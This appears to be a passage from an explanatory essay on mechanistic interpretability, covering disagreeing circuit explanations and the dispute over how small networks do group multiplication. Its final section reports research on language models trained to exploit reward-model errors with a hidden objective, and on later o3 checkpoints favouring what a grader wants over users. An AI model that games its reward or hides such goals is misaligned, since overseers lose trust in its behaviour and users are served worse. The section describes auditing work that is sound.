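- **Parts first.** They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then counted the ways to read each subnetwork's neurons as logical steps. There were about 536 per subnetwork, or 45,543 in total.
- **Algorithm first.** They took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. A match passed if changing the neurons always had the same effect as changing the step. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

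Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another. The first total overstates the problem somewhat, because it separately counts subnetworks that differ by a single connection. Running a subnetwork alone also shows only that it can compute XOR, and the whole network might work differently. The second result is harder to dismiss, because both algorithms passed a test that intervened on the network itself.

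As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of parts-first explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that told handwritten zeros from ones. All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the researchers accept that the problem might not carry over to large models, but they say that anyone who thinks so must show why.

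Researchers can check whether different analyses of one language model agree, even though they cannot list every possible explanation of it. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did this with GPT-2 on a standard task, completing a sentence such as "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". He ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections. When Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about how the model works, 73 per cent of pairs disagreed. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers. The circuits still had some value, since among circuits of equal size the statements agreed more often than those from random circuits.

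Two circuits can also look different and do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits differed in structure but worked about equally well on either kind of word, and a shared core accounted for nearly all of their performance in all but the smallest model. Mahale tested for this possibility and found that his circuits were not interchangeable. The results may differ because he varied the method of analysis, while Makou and colleagues varied the words.

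### When two interpretations are the same

Sun and Toneva propose a way to compare mechanisms without first describing them. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Researchers make variants of two networks by altering parts that do not affect the behaviour. They then check whether each network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If not, the two networks probably share a mechanism. The score runs from 0, when the networks are always distinguishable, to 1, when they never are.

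They first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

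On the "John and Mary" task, scores averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This matches earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But Sun and Toneva used those circuits to decide which parts they could safely alter, so the match is not fully independent confirmation. Their score also counts only similarities that a linear transformation can capture.

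### Claims that an experiment can settle

Researchers do not always need a unique explanation. He and colleagues worked out which claims about a mechanism an experiment can establish. They define *D*\* as the information that each trial gives, on average, for telling the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. With an error rate of at most α, the average number of trials must be at least

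log(1/α) / *D*\*

If *D*\* is 0.01 and α is 5 per cent, about 300 trials are needed. If *D*\* is zero, no number of trials is enough. He and colleagues built two networks with identical outputs but different internal organisation. Watching the outputs could never tell them apart, but recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

They also tested 223 claims about language models with up to 7.6 billion weights and could certify 220 of them. A typical claim was that some set of at most three attention heads is enough to carry an answer. Finding other such sets would not refute this claim, but it would refute the claim that one particular set is *the* mechanism.

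### Rules for inference

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare these problems with similar ones in neuroscience. They propose a starting condition and five principles:

0. Every inference depends on how researchers made the measurement.
1. The unit of explanation, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, is itself a hypothesis.
2. Information that is present may not be used.
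3. Showing that a part matters does not show what it does.
4. Knowing what each part does does not show how the parts work together.
5. Researchers should look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, and then reconsider the unit they began with.

Apáthy and Bethe failed to follow the first principle when they took the neurofibril for the true unit of the nervous system.

For the third, Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream regions, so its effect doesn't directly measure what the silenced region does.

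Their example for the fourth comes from mice preparing to move. When experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area on one side of the brain, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, activity did not recover before the movement was due. Each side could evidently restore the other, which silencing only one side would not have shown.

The principles help researchers avoid treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another, a mistake that supporters of the neuron doctrine sometimes made. But the principles do not provide a way to work out how much evidence a second method adds when it agrees with the first, which depends on which errors the two methods share.

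### Shared errors

| Method | Depends on the chosen inputs | Assumes that concepts are directions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes, though often a large body of text | Yes |
| Ablation or patching of whole components | Yes | No |
| Analysis of weights alone | No | Often |
| Study of training | Depends on the measurement used at each stage | Depends on the measurement |

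Probes and autoencoders often work from the same activations, so both can miss a mechanism that lies in another layer or in how attention moves information. Combining them can still expose an error if researchers also intervene on the model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a truthfulness probe into autoencoder features and found that the features closest to the probe's direction need not be the ones that drive the model's answers.

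The choice of inputs affects almost every method. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), circuits can change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts they give the model. Yavuz also tested two-step questions, such as which country the painter of the Mona Lisa came from. The effects of patching a group of neurons carried over to rewordings of the same question but were much weaker on other two-step questions. Several methods applied to one narrow set of prompts may therefore agree on something that is true only of those prompts.

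The assumption that concepts are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Probes, autoencoders, Sun and Toneva's comparison of networks, and many methods for steering a model's behaviour all rely on it. It has some support, because changing a model's activations along such directions often changes its behaviour as expected. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for it, based on how these networks are built. But all these methods could miss a concept stored in some other form, much as every stain would have missed a very fine bridge between nerve cells.

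Interventions share the weakness that the component being tested may matter to nearly everything the network does, as Yavuz's 12 neurons may have. Random neurons are too easy a comparison, so *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recommends comparing the component with others of the same kind, in the same layer and of similar general importance.

### The most independent pairs

A linear probe and a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer are among the least independent pairs of methods, because they use the same activations and both assume that the network represents features as directions. Removing a direction that a probe has found is not an independent check either, because any error in the direction also affects the intervention.

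A probe and an intervention on whole components make a better pair. The probe's typical error is to find information that the network does not use, whereas ablation tends to miss a component that has a backup. The two methods still usually use the same prompts. Sharma and colleagues blocked an attention link without relying on the probe's directions, and patching then pointed to the same layer, but both interventions used the same networks and the same task.

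Weight analysis and intervention come closest to being independent of each other. Ahmad and colleagues calculated from the weights alone how closely a core neuron's output matched what each later component takes in. Across 81 components, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.73 with γ, the strength of the link as measured by intervention. The calculation used no prompts, so an unlucky choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the correlation. But the two methods were not fully independent, because Ahmad and colleagues had used interventions to confirm which neurons were the core, and both measurements treated a neuron's output as a direction. The calculation also predicted a component's overall effect in the intact network about as well as it predicted γ, so it is better evidence that the components are connected than that the connection explains self-repair.

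## Disputes about network internals tested by several methods

Researchers have disagreed about mechanisms even in networks small enough to search completely. In the best-documented case, two teams trained the same kind of small network on the same task and reached different conclusions, each supported by several tests.

### Two explanations of one network

The task was to multiply the elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into a third, and in which every element has another that undoes it. One example is S₅, the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where the product of two rearrangements is the result of doing one after the other. The network received two rearrangements, *a* and *b*, and had to output their product, *ab*. The order matters, because *ab* and *ba* are often different.

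Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network does this by multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every element of the group, so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix of the product. An irreducible representation is one that does not split into smaller ones. On this account the network takes three steps:

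1. It looks up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. It multiplies them, which gives ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*).
3. It scores each possible answer *c* by the trace of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ undoes *c*. The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and no answer has a higher trace than *c* = *ab*.

Chughtai and colleagues had four kinds of evidence from a network trained on S₅. Two irreducible representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in its output scores. The same two explained almost all the variation in the weights it used to look up *a* and *b*. The hidden neurons fell into two clusters, with 7 using one representation and 119 the other, while 2 never switched on. Removing the part of the activity that matched ρ(*ab*) for the larger representation raised the network's loss, a measure of error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing the parts that matched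 only ρ(*a*) or ρ(*b*) made no difference. They found similar patterns in seven groups, although the representations varied between training runs.

These four results agree, but each test measures how well the network matches patterns from representation theory. A different mechanism that produced the same patterns could pass all four tests.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed such a mechanism. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the main one, such as the rearrangements that leave the fifth object where it is. Its cosets divide the whole group into sets of equal size, in this example according to where the fifth object ends up.

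The simplest example uses two cosets, the even and the odd rearrangements. Two rearrangements of the same kind combine into an even one, just as two even or two odd numbers have an even sum. Suppose a neuron receives +1 if *a* is even and −1 if it is odd, and the reverse for *b*. The two signals cancel whenever the product is even. If *a* is even and *b* is odd, they add up to +2 and the neuron fires. If *a* is odd and *b* is even, they add up to −2, which the network's ReLU function turns into zero, so a second neuron has to detect that case. Other neurons work the same way with finer cosets. One might receive signals that cancel only when the product sends the first object to the fifth position. There are 25 such combinations of object and position, and together they identify every rearrangement without any matrix multiplication.

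To look for this pattern, Stander and colleagues calculated the following for each neuron and each subgroup *H*:

*C* = (sum of the variances within each coset of *H*) / (total variance)

A value of zero means that the neuron's input is constant within every coset. They trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the group of rearrangements of six objects. They then searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ and all 1,455 subgroups of S₆. For more than 99.2 per cent of neurons, at least one subgroup gave a value below 1, and most of those values were below a millionth. Removing the few remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

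They also altered the S₅ networks in ways that should have predictable effects if the coset account is right.

| Change to the network | Expected effect | Mean accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.99% |
| Swap the weights for *a* and *b* | Failure | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's signal | Failure | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | No harm | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | Improvement | 100%, with a much lower loss |

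The last change should help because a coset neuron needs to distinguish zero from everything else, and ReLU discards the negative values. Stander and colleagues pointed out that the representation account gave no reason to expect an improvement. They also found that neurons tied to the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. Neurons tied to different but related subgroups often used the same representation, yet their output weights were uncorrelated.

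Stander and colleagues argued that much of the earlier evidence was equally consistent with a network that uses cosets. For example, they proved that a network which counts the cosets shared by *ab* and *c* will produce scores that correlate with the trace. They also could not find the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues had reported, except in the trivial case that separates even from odd permutations. The two teams disagreed about what was in the network as well as how to interpret it, as Golgi and Cajal had about the baskets of the cerebellum.

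### Proofs as a test of an explanation

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained another 100 networks on S₅ and found that both teams had been right about single neurons. In every network, each neuron used one irreducible representation and its inputs were nearly constant on cosets. Neither property implies the other, so neither team's account explained everything the other had seen.

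A neuron with both properties must have a particular structure, which is easiest to picture for S₄, the rearrangements of four objects. The matrices of one of its representations turn or reflect a tetrahedron onto itself, so all they do to its four corners is shuffle them. For S₅ the corresponding figure has five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions. The signal that a neuron receives from an element *x* is then

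*f*(*x*) = **u**ᵀρ(*x*)**v**

where **u** is one of the corners and **v** is a fixed direction. Each neuron takes one corner for *a* and one for *b*, and a complete circuit has a neuron for every pair.

Chughtai and colleagues had left open why networks learn one of S₅'s two four-dimensional irreducible representations far more often than the other. Wu and colleagues explained this by showing that the common one needs a figure with only 5 corners, and so 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 corners and 100 neurons.

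To test the explanation, they asked whether they could use it to guarantee a network's accuracy without trying every input. They built an idealised network that followed the explanation exactly and calculated the margin by which its score for the right answer exceeded every other score. Then they calculated the most the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin was larger than that difference, the real network had to be right.

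Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average and gave the true accuracy, about 100 per cent. Using the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4 per cent. The guarantee was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for the rest. Inspection showed departures from the explanation, such as missing pairs of corners, in 45 of the networks. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7 per cent. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of their networks.

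The coset account yielded no guarantee for any network. This is weak evidence against the account, because it leaves many details open and Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about each. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence for an explanation, since a badly wrong description of the network would be unlikely to produce one.

They also repeated the interventions in the table on a network in which the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions had therefore not distinguished the coset account from its rivals. Harrison's cultures could distinguish between His's and Held's theories because the theories predicted different results in clotted lymph. Here, several successful predictions had made an incomplete explanation look secure, and the problem became clear only when they tested a case with a known negative answer.

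The dispute ended with the two accounts partly combined. Both teams' observations about single neurons held up, but neither team had explained how the neurons work together to produce the answer.

### Cosets and representations since 2025

The coset account has a gap that does not show up in S₅ and S₆. One of the seven groups that Chughtai and colleagues studied was addition modulo 113, in which each sum is replaced by its remainder after division by 113. Because 113 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing just zero, so it has no useful cosets for a neuron to detect.

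McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed that neurons respond to "approximate cosets" instead. An approximate coset is a run of neighbouring numbers on a circle, where the numbers are placed in an order that suits the neuron. They suggested that this might unite the findings for all groups. But the idea is broad. They proved that any first-layer neuron with a simple wave-shaped response fires on an approximate coset, so finding one adds little to finding the wave. They also made a prediction that was easier to refute, that networks with more than one hidden layer, or with trainable input tables, would need only about as many wave frequencies as the logarithm of the modulus. Their experiments supported this.

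A similar dispute concerned how networks do modular addition. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported two mechanisms, both of which place the numbers on a circle. By their account, networks with trainable attention add the angles of the two numbers (the Clock), while networks with fixed, uniform attention add the two points as vectors (the Pizza).

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined Zhong's original networks. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and analysed each group as a whole. In both the Clock and Pizza networks, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the inputs formed the same filled disc, although the Clock should have produced a circle. The Clock network also had a response that depends on the distance between the two numbers, a feature that was supposed to identify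 the Pizza.

The method could have found a difference if there had been one, because in a third kind of network, which receives the two numbers side by side, it found a torus (the surface of a ring), which needs four dimensions. Re-examining the original specimens was more useful than collecting new ones, as it was when Cajal examined Bethe's slides. But the team shares members with McCracken's and relies on the same simplified model of a neuron, so the two papers are not independent support for a universal algorithm.

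The representation side now also has a mathematical result. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that, for any finite group, training almost surely drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation. The proof covers two-layer networks that square their inputs instead of using ReLU, and it uses an approximation to the loss that holds while the network's outputs are small.

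The neurons in this theorem respond in essentially the form **u**ᵀρ(*x*)**v** that Wu and colleagues had found, but **u** need not be a corner of a figure whose corners the matrices permute. The theorem therefore explains why neurons settle on one representation, which both sides had observed, but not why they are also constant on cosets.

Theory also has not settled which representations a network will learn. He and Wang's team found that their networks tended to learn higher-dimensional representations, which start with a larger share of the random initial weights. Wu and colleagues had attributed the outcome to the number of corners. The two teams used different networks and measured different things, so both could be right. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, notes that researchers still discover which representations a network learns only after training.

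Some of the best recent evidence for cosets comes from a related task, keeping a running product of a long sequence of group elements. Zhang and Li (2026) trained networks on this task in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*. On a group of 12 elements, one transformer placed the product in the correct coset of four elements 99.96 per cent of the time but named the exact element only 24.98 per cent of the time. A network that tracked only the coset and picked at random within it would name the exact element about one time in four. This explanation has no adjustable numbers, so its prediction for a second group, where the cosets had eight elements, could easily have failed, but accuracy within the correct coset fell to about one in eight, as predicted.

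Zhang and Li also looked inside recurrent networks, which update a stored state at every step. The group A₅ consists of the rotations of a dodecahedron, so its matrices rearrange the dodecahedron's 20 corners. For this group, the average states for 20 cosets lay close to those corners. When Zhang and Li swapped this part of the state between two sequences, the network's later predictions matched the coset of the sequence that supplied it. Wu and colleagues had described this kind of structure in a different architecture, and the swap showed that the recurrent network uses it.

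### Are features real units?

Nobody in the dispute over group multiplication doubted that the neuron was a reasonable unit to start from, although Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues made progress by studying whole clusters. In language models, researchers disagree about which unit to study. Hu and colleagues describe evidence for and against using single neurons. How selectively a neuron responds is sometimes a poor guide to how much it matters for the task, but researchers have also found single neurons that have a clear meaning, and manipulating them changes what the network does.

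Some researchers hoped that the features learned by sparse autoencoders would be the network's basic units, as cells are the basic units of tissue. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested two requirements for this to be true.

Leask and colleagues tested whether the features an autoencoder finds in a network are a complete list and whether they are the smallest units. To test completeness, they moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of these features improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of the network's activity, which means its own list was incomplete. They then trained a second autoencoder on the features themselves, and many of them split into smaller ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

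These tests count against a single correct list of features, but they do not show that features are meaningless. A molecule is real even though it consists of atoms. The recurring regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found are better candidates for stable units than single features. But all their runs applied one method to the same activations, so their agreement does not show that a region functions as a unit in the network, or that a method without the assumption that concepts are directions would find it.

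Hu and colleagues recommend testing a proposed unit against the levels above and below it. If a single neuron seems to carry some information, researchers should check whether the rest of the population carries it too. For example, in experiments on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, researchers could still read task information from the population's activity after excluding the neurons that responded selectively to it. When a pattern spans many neurons, researchers should check whether a few of them are enough to produce the behaviour.

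The stable level of description may also be higher than any feature. Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models in which the algorithm stayed much the same across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. This resembles Golgi's view that nerve cells act in groups. But unlike a nerve cell, which has a membrane whether or not it works alone, a feature has no such boundary. Whether it counts as a unit depends on how well it explains what the network does, so a sharper image could not end the dispute as the electron microscope did for nerve cells.

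### Hidden goals with a known answer

When no image can settle a question, researchers can test their methods on a network built so that they already know the answer. Sun and Toneva did this by checking their comparison score on networks with hand-written algorithms. They then applied the score to GPT-2, where nobody knows the answer, to compare how it predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. The average score was 0.48. Scores were higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they had expected to depend mostly on grammar. This result is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the first test because they could only check it against their expectations.

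Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to a more serious question in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues first taught a language model about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited errors they had never rewarded it for exploiting, so it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model, even by exploiting its errors.

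Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the organisers had done. Three found the hidden objective, with methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find it.

The organisers already knew the objective, so they could check the three teams' answers directly rather than rely on their agreement. This let the exercise test whether such methods can lead to a correct answer, which nobody could test for the Golgi stain before the electron microscope. It is harder to tell which method led to the teams' success. The unsuccessful team had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data, so its failure does not show which of the two was needed. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident, because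 the organisers had to put it into the training data.

To identify a goal that nobody deliberately put into a model, researchers need a situation in which rival explanations predict different behaviour. A model whose goal is to help its users will usually give the same answers as one whose goal is a high score, because graders mostly reward helpful answers. Researchers could therefore run many ordinary tests and get consistent results that favour neither explanation.

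Højmark and colleagues (July 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader wanted.

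A general wish to be helpful does not explain that trend, because the helpful choice and the rewarded choice were no longer the same. However, the experiment works only if the models absorbed the beliefs. If later versions had learned the beliefs about the grader better than those about users, they might have made the rewarded choice more often without caring more about reward.
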